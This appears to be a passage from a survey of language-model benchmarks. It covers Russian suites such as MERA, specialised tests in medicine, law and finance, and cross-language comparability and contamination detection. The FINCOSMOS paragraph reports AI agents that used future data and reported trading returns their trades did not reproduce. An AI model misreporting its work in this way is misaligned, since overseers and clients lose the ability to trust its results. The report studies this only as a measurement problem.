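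The gap between GigaChat-3.1-Ultra and GPT-5.4 is 10.9 points, but the models ran under different conditions. GPT-5.4 ran with a high reasoning setting, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers. GigaChat's page lists no such setting, and its output in the arithmetic tasks stopped at the first line break. GigaChat scored 48.5% on multi-step arithmetic, and GPT-5.4 scored 100%. On a puzzle about the longest sequence two strings share, the scores were 17.0% and 97.4%. Those two tasks contribute 8.8 points to the gap between the averages. On PARus, which tests common sense, GigaChat led, 95.6% to 83.0%.

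### Pictures, sound and specialised work

The alliance has also extended MERA beyond general text. It launched MERA Industrial in June 2025 and MERA Code a month later, according to www1.ru's *MERA Code* (2025). The industrial leaderboard has results for agriculture and medicine. SWE-MERA followed in September 2025, and MERA's *Find a benchmark* describes it as a test of coding under conditions close to real software development.

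MERA Multi tests models that take in images, audio or video along with text. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues, 2025) presents its 18 tasks, 11 with images, four with audio and three with video. According to the abstract, the team created all 18 datasets from scratch, but the body of the paper describes 11 as new and private and seven as compiled from open data. Developers could already have trained their models on the open data, so those seven datasets carry a greater risk of contamination.

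To trace any misuse, the team lays a watermark over each image and video frame and adds an inaudible signal to the audio. A watermark could make the task harder, so the team compared scores on marked and unmarked files for eight models in each of the three media. The estimated difference stayed below 4% in all 24 comparisons, even at the upper end of the confidence interval, and below 1% in 14.

A watermark can identify a file in someone's training data, but most companies don't show that data to outsiders, so the team built a detector that needs only the model. It makes small changes to a test item, such as removing or swapping words, and compares how well the model predicts the original and altered versions. A model that trained on the item should react differently to the changes. In simulated leaks, where the team deliberately trained models on test data, the detector ranked a leaked item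 above a clean one about 89% of the time for images, 88% for video and 81% for audio. These figures are averages over the models that the team used to build and check the detector, so it may do less well on others.

The total score combines quality with breadth:

total = average score on the tasks attempted × share of the benchmark attempted

The three media have equal weight. Qwen3-Omni, an open-weight model from Alibaba, averaged 56.3 and covered 88.9% of the benchmark, for a total of 50.0, the highest. GPT-4.1 averaged 47.8 but attempted only the image tasks, a third of the benchmark, so its total is 15.9. A small Qwen model averaged 31.3 but attempted both images and video, so its total is higher, at 20.9. Chervyakov and colleagues also publish the parts of the score separately, and the image column is the relevant one for a user who needs a model to read documents.

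They also measure how much answer format lowers scores. Each answer gets an exact-match score and a second score from a model judge, which decides whether the answer means the same as the reference. The judge's scores were consistently higher, because many answers were right but not in the required form and exact match alone would have counted them as failures.

### Judging longer answers

The first version of MERA left out tasks such as writing an essay or a letter because Fenogenova and colleagues knew of no reliable automatic way to score them. *Eye of Judgement* (2025) introduces POLLUX, an open benchmark that fills part of this gap. POLLUX uses the kinds of Russian writing tasks that people commonly give to assistants and scores each answer on separate criteria, so users can see what a model did badly.

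People can't read every answer from every new model, so the POLLUX team also released two model judges, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The team reports that the judges' scores agree closely with people's. Model judges tend to have biases, such as giving higher scores to longer answers or to answers in a particular position, and the team tried to reduce these by varying the synthetic data used to train them. The benchmark tests open-ended Russian more directly than MERA's short answers can, but developers who rely on it also rely on a model to judge the quality of the answers.

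### Combining native and translated tests

No single suite covers everything, so developers combine several. T-Tech used localised English tests such as the Russian IFEval. In *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery*, Podolskiy, Molokov and colleagues (2025) used a wider mix to test the Russian of Gamayun, a small 1.5-billion-parameter model they had trained from scratch in 12 languages. Their mix was MERA, the Russian parts of seven multilingual tests (including Global MMLU and XNLI), and INCLUDE, the collection of local exams.

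The translated tests cover general knowledge, and much of INCLUDE's Russian part has little to do with Russian culture, since it includes questions from driving exams and medical protocols. RuBIN addresses this gap with 5,000 multiple-choice questions in which the model has to complete a proverb, song, film quotation or meme from its beginning. A native speaker should be able to answer them without looking anything up.

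| Model | MERA | RuBIN |
|---|---|---|
| Gamayun | 38.1 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36.4 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, adapted to Russian | 33.7 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Gamayun led on both tests. Podolskiy and colleagues argue that a small model needs Russian text from the start of its training to absorb the culture, and that adapting a foreign model later isn't enough. The adapted Qwen2.5 did slightly worse than the original on both tests, which is consistent with their argument. But the differences are small, and the people who built Gamayun also wrote RuBIN. The clearest result is that none of these models knew much. Llama did no better than guessing, and Gamayun scored only about ten points higher.

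### The 2026 rebuild

The organisers began replacing MERA's text tests in the summer of 2026. In July the AI Alliance (2026) launched a leaderboard for mathematical and logical reasoning in Russian, with four sets of problems. One has 310 problems from Russian and Moscow olympiads. Another is a translation of 724 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, from 1983 to 2025. Those have been public in English for years, often with solutions, so a model may remember the answers. The third set, Luzitania, was designed to avoid this. It favours problems first published in languages other than English, which were translated into Russian, and some of them were reworded. The fourth consists of puzzles that a program generates, such as tracking characters as they move between rooms, so no model can have seen them before.

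MERA Text 2.0 followed on 1 September. The AI Alliance (2026) explained that the strongest models now match or exceed people's scores on several of the old tasks, and that they differ little from one another. The new version introduced 12 private tests in four categories, and few of their items could have come from an English test. Three tests deal with understanding people, for example through riddles and humour. Three more cover Russian culture and language, including regional vocabulary and a test named RUBIN that, like Podolskiy and colleagues' benchmark, covers memes, songs and films. An "agentic" category tests skills that a model needs to operate software, such as following many instructions at once and calling the right tool. The last category, reasoning, includes a test of words that can mean opposite things, such as the Russian verb *прослушать*, which can mean to listen to something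 all the way through or to fail to hear it.

The way of combining scores changed too. Within each category, MERA Text 2.0 uses a geometric mean, which for three tasks is

category score = (a × b × c)^(1/3)

If a model scores 90, 90 and 30, its ordinary average is 70 but its geometric mean is about 62. A serious weakness in one skill therefore lowers the score more under the new formula, and two strong results can no longer hide a failure, as they could for Golden Transformer in 2021. The drawback is that the new formula also penalizes format errors more. GPT-5.4's unexplained zero in coding lowered its ordinary average over 15 tasks by 6 points. Under the geometric mean, a single zero would reduce the whole category's score to zero.

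## How are gaps in medicine, law and finance filled, in English and beyond?

A high score on a general suite such as MERA doesn't show whether a model can review a contract or advise a patient. For specialised fields, researchers first combined existing English datasets into suites modelled on GLUE. In newer tests, doctors and lawyers write the questions or the marking criteria, which costs far more. The best systems now answer over 90% of finance exam questions correctly, but the best of 13 models tested on legal research in 2026 got fewer than half of the questions fully right. Translating a specialised test is riskier than translating a general one, because the right answer can differ between countries.

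### What general tests miss

Technical vocabulary causes trouble before a model starts on a task, when text is split into pieces. Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, examined how BERT, whose vocabulary comes from Wikipedia and books, splits medical words. It keeps "insulin" whole but breaks the drug name "naloxone" into four pieces and "acetyltransferase", a type of enzyme, into seven. Most of the pieces have no medical meaning, so the model has to learn the term from fragments.

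Legal terms are harder to spot because many look like ordinary words. An "executed" contract is signed and in force, and a "party" is a legal entity. In *LexGLUE*, Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues (2021) also point to long sentences with unusual word order and to documents thousands of words long. BERT and similar models accept at most 512 tokens at a time. For three of their seven datasets, the team ran such models on each paragraph of a case separately and added a small network to combine the results.

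Test questions in specialist fields cost more to write and mark than general ones because they require experts. For example, only someone with medical training can reliably tell whether advice about a drug is safe. In law, Chalkidis and colleagues took most of their rules for selecting tasks from SuperGLUE, but dropped its ban on specialist knowledge and favoured tasks that need legal expertise.

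### The first suites: BLURB and LexGLUE

Gu and colleagues built BLURB (Biomedical Language Understanding and Reasoning Benchmark) to test the common assumption that a model for a specialised field should be trained on general text before text from that field. The suite combines 13 public datasets based on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Its tasks include marking the names of diseases and genes and deciding whether an abstract answers a research question. The team left out hospital notes because they differ so much from research papers that models trained on the notes did poorly on the papers.

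The team also trained its own model, PubMedBERT, on nothing but 14 million PubMed abstracts.

| Model | Training text | BLURB score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Wikipedia and books | 76.1 |
| RoBERTa | Ten times as much general text | 76.5 |
| BioBERT | BERT's text, then PubMed | 80.3 |
| PubMedBERT | PubMed only | 81.2 |

PubMedBERT beat BERT on all 13 datasets, while the extra general text used to train RoBERTa barely helped. Part of PubMedBERT's gain came from building its vocabulary from PubMed, since a version with BERT's vocabulary scored lower, at 80.0.

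Much of PubMedBERT's five-point lead over BERT on BLURB comes from very small tests. BLURB averages the datasets within each of six task types and then averages the types, so that the five datasets on finding names don't dominate. As a result, sentence similarity counts for a sixth of the total with only 20 test pairs. Sentence similarity and question answering together have 660 test items and account for about two-thirds of the lead.

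LexGLUE followed a year later with seven English datasets. In two of them, a model reads the facts of a case at the European Court of Human Rights and predicts which articles of the human rights convention the state violated or allegedly violated. Other tasks include spotting unfair clauses in terms of service from companies like eBay and picking the correct summary of an American court ruling from five options.

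Legal-BERT, trained on legislation, contracts and court cases, averaged a macro-F1 of 72.0, compared with 69.5 for BERT and 70.5 for the best general model. Its advantage was clearest on American court cases. Even a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases beat every general model at sorting US Supreme Court opinions by subject. However, a larger version of RoBERTa, trained only on general text, matched or beat the legal models on some tasks. Chalkidis and colleagues took this as a reason to train larger legal models, but it was also an early sign that size could make up for a lack of specialised training.

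Cost and law shaped what LexGLUE contains. Its labels come from official court and archive records, so no lawyers had to be hired as annotators. It has no human baseline because having experts redo the work would have been expensive. Contracts are often trade secrets or under copyright, so LexGLUE takes its contract clauses from filings that the US Securities and Exchange Commission makes public. Court decisions contain personal data, and many otherwise public rulings are not online because there is still no reliable way to remove that data.

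### Grading advice about health

Unlike LexGLUE, whose tasks all have a fixed set of answers, OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests the full-sentence advice people want when they ask a chatbot about a symptom. It contains 5,000 conversations, most of them generated by models. This avoids exposing patients' private messages, but real patients may write less clearly. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians across 60 countries. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with its own Chinese test, reports that the physicians wrote 48,562 marking criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

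*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has a point value, which is negative if the criterion describes something an answer should avoid. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the highest possible total. Suppose a question about chest pain has three criteria: advising the user to call an ambulance (+10), asking about other symptoms (+5) and suggesting a wait until morning (−8). An answer that does only the first two scores 15/15. An answer that advises calling an ambulance but also suggests waiting scores 2/15, or about 13%.

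The survey reports that the average score of the strongest models doubled within a year. But the worst of several answers to the same question scored about a third lower than the average, and models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. A patient usually sees only one answer, so the average overstates how safe the advice is.

HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to decide whether each answer meets each criterion, and changing this grader changes the scores. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on a family of medical models, used a different model to grade answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On one part of HealthBench, the scores were 6.4 points lower than those OpenAI had published. On two others, gpt-oss-120b scored higher at low reasoning effort than OpenAI had reported at high effort. Two developers' HealthBench scores are therefore comparable only if both used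 the same grader.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compared the physicians' 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a later version of HealthBench, with clinical guidelines. It excluded 150 that weren't about medicine and found that guidelines supported 89% of the rest. Guidelines contradicted 28 criteria, so a model that followed the guidelines would lose points on those criteria.

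A criterion can be medically correct and still measure badly. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used a model to look for design faults and flagged 29.6% of the same test's criteria for combining several requirements. If a six-point criterion asks for both a diagnosis and a follow-up test, an answer that gives only the diagnosis earns nothing. The model also flagged 65.4% as misaligned or too rigid. That rate is high for an automatic check, and some flags may be mistaken, but developers have put far more effort into measuring models than into checking the criteria.

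### From legal reasoning to legal research

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 English tasks from 36 sources. Lawyers and legal scholars on the team contributed tasks they thought were useful in practice or interesting as tests of reasoning. Like MMLU, LegalBench needs no large training set, so the team could put its effort into covering a wider range of tasks.

The tasks cover six types of reasoning, four of them based on the steps that American law students learn. Suppose someone sues a company that sells mostly in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. A lawyer first spots the issue, which is where the company has its principal place of business. The lawyer then recalls the Supreme Court's rule that this is where the senior officers direct the company, applies it to the fact that the chief executive and the board work in California,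 and concludes that the answer is California. The other two types are interpreting legal texts and analysing legal arguments. Scoring the types separately shows whether a model that reaches wrong conclusions doesn't know the rule or can't apply it.

Each LegalBench task isolates one skill, but practising lawyers must also find the relevant law. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the whole job with 413 open-ended questions on American law. Fifteen practising attorneys, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed the questions, spending about four attorney-hours on each and about 1,650 in total. Vals AI, the testing company that produced the benchmark, has published only five of the questions to keep the rest out of training data.

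The models could search the web and a database of court opinions for up to three hours per question. An answer counts as fully correct only if it meets every one of the attorneys' criteria, about nine on average, and its citations check out. This is strict, but a missed exception can reverse a legal conclusion. These are some of the results:

| Model | Fully correct (%) | Partial credit (%) | Fully correct without tools (%) |
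|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9 | 85.4 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0 | 83.4 | 6.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.2 | 82.7 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8 | 83.2 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6 | 68.0 | 2.2 |

Small failure rates add up under this rule. A model that met each of nine criteria 90% of the time, independently, would meet all nine only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). In about 41% of the failures, though, the model missed a criterion that the attorneys had given the highest weight. Another 4.3% of all runs met every criterion but cited an invalid source.

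The models did much worse without tools, so their results depended mostly on finding and reading the law rather than on what they had memorised. But more searching didn't guarantee a better result. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question and got 15.5% fully right, while Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 29 calls. Across all 13 models, an average of 44.2% of answers on health law were fully correct, compared with 14.9% on family law. The test leaves out work with no single right answer, such as negotiating or planning a strategy.

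Testers haven't agreed on how to grade open-ended legal work. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), some grade answers against criteria, while others ask experts which of two answers is better. Most tests with expert labels are closed, which protects the questions but prevents outsiders from checking the experts' judgements.

### Finance exams and financial news

Professional exams are a ready source of questions for testing models in finance. *The CLEF-2026 FinMMEval Lab* (2026) describes earlier financial tests as mostly in one language and limited to narrow tasks. The lab, held at CLEF 2026, a European conference where teams compete on shared evaluation tasks, used exam questions for one of its three tasks. The other two required short answers based on company reports and news, and trading decisions.

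*Overview of FinMMEval 2026 Task 1* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a finance exam task with 200 multiple-choice questions each in English, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. Guessing would score between 25% and 27.5%. The best systems got 97.5% right in English and Arabic, 96.5% in Chinese and 92.0% in Hindi. The questions come from different exams in each language, so the lower Hindi score doesn't show that models are worse at finance in Hindi.

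The scores measure whole systems, which can include tools as well as a model. The team that ranked first in English, Chinese and Arabic combined Google's Gemini with web search. A team that simply asked GPT-5.2 for the answers came fifth in English with 83.0%. The organisers kept the answer key hidden, but the English and Chinese questions come from a previously released collection, so a system with web search could have come across some of them.

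In the second task, each question is in English, but the evidence includes financial news in English, Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and Greek. Xie, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of FinMMEval 2026 Task 2*, began with 408 questions and dropped 152 because they matched questions already published with answers. They scored answers to the remaining 256 with ROUGE-1, an F1 score over single words that combines precision (the share of the answer's words that are also in the reference answer) and recall (the share of the reference answer's words that are also in the answer). The best of 12 systems scored 31.2%, and less than a point separated the top four.

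These low scores don't necessarily mean the answers are bad, because a correct answer in different words could score close to zero. A wrong answer can also score high. If the reference is "net profit rose by 12% in 2025" and a system answers "net profit fell by 12% in 2025", six of the seven words match and the F1 is 86%. Xie and colleagues recommend adding a check on facts in future editions. Word overlap is easy to compute, but a finance test needs a person or a program to check the figures.

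### When the right answer depends on the country

Most legal tests and datasets still concern English-language law, but English dominates less than in language research as a whole. An updated version of *Natural Language Processing in the Legal Domain* covers 932 papers published between 2013 and 2024, each labelled by hand according to the language of the legal texts it analyses. English accounted for 54% and Chinese for 10%, while German, French, Portuguese, Japanese and Italian each had between 3% and 5%. In Barkhordar and colleagues' count of general language-processing papers, 78% studied only English. The samples and methods differ, but a lower share in law makes sense because a researcher who wants to help French lawyers has to work with French law, which is mostly in French.

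Because laws differ between jurisdictions, translating a legal test often produces a bad one. A Hindi translation of LegalBench's question about a company's principal place of business would still be about American federal courts. Worse, a translation may keep an answer that is wrong for its new readers. LexGLUE labels clauses as unfair under European Union consumer law, but the same clauses might be lawful elsewhere. INCLUDE-2.0 calls such questions region-conditional, and a translator can't fix them without knowing the local law.

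Builders have therefore gone to local sources. LEXTREME combines existing legal datasets in 24 languages, and LawBench tests knowledge of Chinese law. Drozdov and colleagues note that LawBench, like LegalBench, consists of single-turn tasks, so neither shows whether a model can research a question from start to finish. *BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) uses Indian material and covers law, finance, agriculture and Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine, in English and Hindi. More than 29 models did better in English than in Hindi in all four fields. For medicine, *ClinConsensus* has 2,500 cases localised for China, each with 30 criteria. An answer that meets fewer than ten gets no credit, so unlike in HealthBench, a few good points can't make up for an otherwise poor answer.

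#### Medical questions from Africa

Even a test in English can be written for a different country from the one where it is used. *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) contains 15,275 English medical questions from 621 contributors in 16 African countries. About 4,000 are multiple-choice exam questions, and 10,000 are questions a patient might ask. The team told contributors to use only African sources and no preparation material for the American medical licensing exam.

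Medical practice differs between countries for several reasons. Some children get a vaccine earlier or later because clinics are hard to reach, cancer patients often first see a doctor at a later stage, and rashes look different on dark skin. The local hospital may also not have the best treatment.

GPT-4o scored highest on the expert-written exam questions, with 79%, which was 8.9 points below its score on MedQA, a set of American licensing exam questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap was 5.6 points. Olatunji and colleagues suggest that the models learned mostly from Western medical text. But unfamiliar local knowledge may not explain the whole gap, because models did relatively well on questions that mention African places. Medical trainees wrote most of those questions, though, which may be easier than the experts' questions. MedQA has also been public since 2020, so models may have seen some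 of its questions in training.

The contributors earned $5 to $100 an hour, depending on their expertise and the difficulty of the task. The team checked clinicians' credentials before letting them judge whether answers were correct. Other raters scored only relevance, helpfulness and fit with the local setting. They preferred the models' answers to those written by clinicians, but this doesn't show that the models' advice is sound.

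#### Health questions from Indian communities

Samiksha, a test in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, is based on what people in India want to know. To build it, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*) interviewed five civil-society organisations that work on health, most of which already ran chatbots. They drew themes such as pregnancy and care for the elderly from the interviews, and paid 15 native speakers to write questions. The questions include whether someone with low blood pressure can fast for Shivratri, a Hindu festival, and whether papaya leaves help against dengue fever.

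The writers produced 810 questions from scratch and localised another 780 from the chatbots' records after the team had removed personal information. They earned 10 rupees (roughly 11 US cents) per question, which is why such a test is much cheaper than one that needs four hours of a lawyer's time.

The team had 23 native speakers rate three models' answers for clarity, helpfulness, completeness and accuracy. It did not write reference answers because doctors' time was too expensive and the right answer to many of the questions depends on the person's family, income or access to a clinic. Overall, the raters preferred the answers from Alibaba's Qwen3, ahead of those from Sarvam-M, which an Indian company built for Indian languages.

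Samiksha's accuracy rating only records whether an answer seemed correct to people without medical training, so a fluent but dangerous answer could score well. Model judges were no substitute for these raters, since they gave nearly every answer top marks and their ratings had a correlation of only about 0.13 with people's. Samiksha is therefore better at showing whether an answer is understandable and useful than whether it is medically correct, which a doctor would still have to check.

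### Testing models against a profession's own rules

*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) creates test items directly from local rules, without translating a test or asking experts to write one. It uses 15 Russian codes of professional ethics, for notaries, doctors, accountants and others. A model extracted the clauses, invented a professional situation for each suitable one, and wrote a request that would breach it. It also wrote a legitimate request set in the same situation, because a tested model could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything. This produced 3,433 pairs of requests. The improper requests sound routine. For example, a procurement officer may ask for help justifying a choice of supplier, which is improper only because the code forbids it.

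The team tested 14 models, or combinations of a model and a reasoning setting, on 279 of the improper requests and their legitimate counterparts. A model judge compared each answer with the clause. These are some of the results:

| Model | Improper requests: answer did not breach the code (%) | Legitimate requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 71.7 | 2.9 |
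| YandexGPT 5.1 | 24.0 | 0.4 |
| GigaChat 3.1 10B | 18.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.4 | 0.0 |
| RuadaptQwen3-32B | 13.6 | 0.0 |

Eleven of the 14 models breached the code on more than 60% of the improper requests. Models built for Russian generally did no better, and RuadaptQwen3-32B, a version of Qwen3-32B adapted to Russian, did about as badly as the original. The best models declined improper requests but still fulfilled nearly all the legitimate ones. Of the 551 answers that included a warning but no refusal, 400 still contained text that breached the code.

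The models did best on clauses that protect confidential information, scoring 61% against 28% on the rest. Anichkov and colleagues think this is because general safety training already covers privacy. The models seldom refused to help because of duties specific to a profession, such as disclosing a conflict of interest.

Writing 3,433 such pairs by hand would be expensive, but this method can produce new ones from any professional code. The team also ran it on two English-language codes from other countries. Specialists who read a sample rated 99.5% of the improper requests as fully plausible for the profession. However, a close reading of 745 clauses found that a written answer alone could breach only about one in five. For instance, a written answer can't show whether a doctor treats patients with respect.

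Copyright is another obstacle, because it protects all 15 codes. For each clause, the team publishes a description, its location in the document and a digital fingerprint that users can compare with their own copy. Even so, the team released the tasks for only ten codes, about 65% of the pairs. The withheld tasks include those for the code for chartered financial analysts, which supplied 516 of the improper requests.

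### Do strong general models make specialised tests unnecessary?

A specialised test might add nothing to a general one if one general model is best at everything, and there is evidence that one is. Chalkidis and colleagues' legal models beat general ones of the same size in 2021, but general models beat biomedical ones of similar size on AfriMed-QA in 2024. *LexRubric* (2026), which tests open-ended Chinese legal tasks, found that the strongest general models beat most of the models trained for law, probably because the legal models were mostly older and smaller. LegalOne-8B, a small legal model, still scored 65.1%, higher than several general models, so specialised training can help where a small model is needed.

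That is a reason to prefer a general model, but the model still needs testing on specialised work, because the 2026 results suggest that general scores don't predict how well it does that work. Systems built on general models correctly answered up to 97.5% of FinMMEval's exam questions, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got at most 43% of the legal research questions fully right. Those two tests cover different fields, but *LexRubric* compares exams and practice within law. Most of its strong models scored higher on judicial exam questions than on legal consultation, where they have to work out what the client wants and organise the facts.

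*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) explains why this matters for people who can't afford a lawyer. Tests such as LegalBench present a clear legal question, but someone has already done the lawyer's work of turning a client's story into that question. High scores are therefore a reasonable guide for a lawyer using a model, but a much weaker one for a tenant who doesn't know which details of a dispute with a landlord are legally relevant.

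The objection is stronger for exams. The best systems reach 97.5% on one multiple-choice finance test, which leaves little room to separate them, so developers could drop it without losing much. Drozdov and colleagues tested models released between February and June 2026, and newer models may soon do well on legal research too. Showing that would still require a test of complete tasks.

*FINCOSMOS* (November 2026), a more recent example, asks AI agents to turn an investor's wishes into a trading strategy and test it on past data. Four general-purpose agents made 120 attempts at ten tasks, and none was acceptable. Only 25 attempts delivered the strategy the investor wanted. Of those, 15 used no data from after the cutoff date, and 14 of the 15 also tested the strategy without giving it access to future prices. None of the 14 delivered trades that reproduced the reported returns.

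The tasks are solvable, and the agents can learn them from the test's feedback. The investor approved 23% of the sessions, but all of them failed a check by a program. The client's satisfaction did not prove that the work was correct, and neither did the ratings from people without medical training in AfriMed-QA and Samiksha.

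## Can scores from different languages be compared and trusted?

FinMMEval's Arabic and Hindi scores can't be compared directly, because each language had its own finance exam. Using the same questions in both languages would remove that problem, but the exam in at least one language would be a translation of one written for somewhere else. Small samples, leaked test items and scoring rules designed for English can distort the comparison further.

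### The same questions or local ones

A parallel test asks the same questions in every language. If the translations are equally good, a model's lower score in Hausa than in French can't be due to harder questions. But the test loses questions that don't work in every language. Han and colleagues dropped an item from all 61 languages of MuBench if it failed their checks in any one of them. This removed no items from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but it removed 28% of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Strict checks therefore push a parallel test towards subjects that are the same everywhere.

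Native tests use different questions in each language, so they can't show whether a model works as well in one language as in another. INCLUDE-2.0, for example, has Twi questions from Ghana and Slovak questions from Slovakia. If a model scores 60% in Twi and 70% in Slovak, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the exams. The test can still rank models for Twi speakers, because every model answers the same Twi questions.

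A human baseline in each language would help. If a model scores 80% on both a Hindi and an Arabic exam, and people average 90% on the Hindi exam and 75% on the Arabic one, the model is 10 points behind people in Hindi and 5 points ahead in Arabic. But baselines depend on who takes the test, as the wide gap between crowdworkers and experts on MMLU showed, so using accountants for the Hindi baseline and crowdworkers for the Arabic one would make the comparison worse. INCLUDE-2.0 instead pairs each native question with an English translation. A model's drop from English to the original language is easier to compare across languages than its raw scores, because the two versions of each question should be about equally difficult.

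### Anchor items

A third method, used by exam boards, is to put some of the same questions, called anchor items, into two otherwise different exams. If two groups of students do equally well on the anchors but one group does worse on the rest, its exam was probably harder. A Turkish and an Amharic test could likewise share 50 translated questions and fill the rest with questions originally written in each language. This works only if the shared questions are equally difficult in both languages.

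Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested that assumption. They ran about 100 open-weight models on MGSM, the translated mathematics test, in 11 languages and on Global MMLU in seven. Then they estimated each question's difficulty separately in each language with item response theory. In its simplest form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

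P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If translation left difficulty alone, the questions would fall in the same order, from easiest to hardest, in every language. They only partly did. Agreement on MGSM, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones, was 0.54. The orders were fairly similar in German and Russian, with a correlation of 0.72, but hardly related in French and Telugu, at 0.19. In Global MMLU, science questions kept their order better than other subjects did.

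The models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and some may barely be able to process Telugu. Part of the disorder could therefore be due to chance, since a model that can't process a question may still answer it correctly.

Dhar and colleagues looked for the questions responsible by using the quarter whose ranks moved least between languages as anchors. The anchors show how much harder a language is overall, and any question whose difficulty shifts well beyond that amount is suspect. If the anchors are 0.5 harder in Swahili than in English and another question is 1.3 harder, that question has an unexplained shift of 0.8, which would lower a model's chance of answering it correctly from 50% to 31%. The team concludes that the instability comes from specific questions, so test builders could find and remove them. But the method would miss a fault that affects every question equally.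 If the whole Swahili translation is stilted, the anchors become harder too, and the lower scores look like the models' weakness in Swahili.

The study also found that the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones differ greatly between languages. On MGSM, agreement between languages on which questions these are was only 0.19. This weakens the proposal to save experts' time by keeping only those questions, since a shortlist made in English may work poorly for Bengali.

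### How much of a gap is chance?

Any score depends partly on which questions happened to be in the test. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A model that scores 70% on 500 questions has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.040, or 4 points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 74%. MGSM has only 250 questions per language, which widens the margin to 5.7 points at the same score.

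The margin of error on a difference between two languages depends on whether the tests share the same questions. Suppose a model scores 3 points lower in Swahili than in English. If each score comes from a different set of 500 questions, the margin on the difference is about 5.7 points, so the gap may be due to chance. If both sets are translations of the same 500 questions, the results can be compared question by question. Say the model got 30 questions right only in English and 15 right only in Swahili. The other questions don't affect the difference, and the margin shrinks to about 2.6 points, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. This is a strong practical reason to use parallel tests.

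These margins cover only sampling error. They don't account for bad translations, wrong answer keys or leaked questions, and the errors these cause don't shrink as a test gets longer. Testing many languages also produces false positives. Comparing two equally good models in 42 languages, with a 5% risk of a false positive each time, should produce about two "significant" differences by chance.

### What an average can hide

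Developers usually publish a macro-average over languages, which gives Igbo the same weight as Spanish. When a benchmark covers many languages, a very low score in one of them barely lowers the average. For example, a model that scores 94% in 41 languages and 25%, the guessing rate, in a 42nd still averages 92.4%. Gemini 3.5 Flash has a high average on INCLUDE-2.0, but Romanou and colleagues found that it did no better than guessing in Oromo.

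A developer can also raise the average without improving the model by leaving out its weakest language. Publishing the lowest score and the full list of scores next to the average would prevent both problems. This would require no extra testing, since the developer needs the separate scores to calculate the average.

### How leaked questions cross languages

Contamination can make a score meaningless, no matter how many questions the test has. Sometimes the score is suspiciously high, as with the near-perfect result that exposed the probable leak in the Russian RUSSE task, but usually there is no such sign. Translation makes leaks harder to spot, because a developer who searches the training data for a test's English wording can miss an Arabic translation of it.

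In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) deliberately leaked translated test questions into training data. They trained four small open-weight models on English practice material plus none, 10%, 50% or all of the MMLU test questions in Arabic, then gave them the original English test. All four improved as the share of Arabic questions grew. Mistral 7B rose from 57.7% to 69.0% and Llama 3.2 1B from 33.2% to 43.1%, while Qwen3 1.7B gained least, from 55.3% to 58.1%. The test questions made up far more of the training data than they would in a real leak, where a test is a tiny part of a huge body of text. Results on XQuAD, a reading test, were mixed, probably because the model is given the passage containing the answer anyway.

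Two existing detection methods mostly missed the leak because they look for traces of the English wording. One, which looks for words that a model predicts with unusual confidence, did worse than chance on MMLU. Abbas and colleagues propose checking how often a model gives the same answer in English, Arabic and French. For Qwen, that share rose from 9% without a leak to 80% when half of the Arabic questions were in its training data. But it changed only modestly for Mistral, which had gained the most from the leak. A model that answers correctly without a leak will also be consistent, so high consistency is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove a leak.

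Uppadhyay and colleagues cite earlier work showing that exposure to an English test also inflates a model's scores on translations of that test. Developers reported three contamination checks for the model releases in the audit, all using techniques designed for English.

### Two ways to detect a leak

Uppadhyay and colleagues applied two methods to seven open-weight models. Like MERA Multi's detector, both methods infer a leak from a model's behaviour, without access to its training data.

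#### STAMP

*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) presents the first method for authors who want to know whether a developer has trained on their text. Before publishing a test, the author has a language model rewrite each question several times, each time with a different hidden watermark. To add a watermark, the model slightly favors words from a random part of the vocabulary, which a secret key selects. The author publishes one version and keeps the others private.

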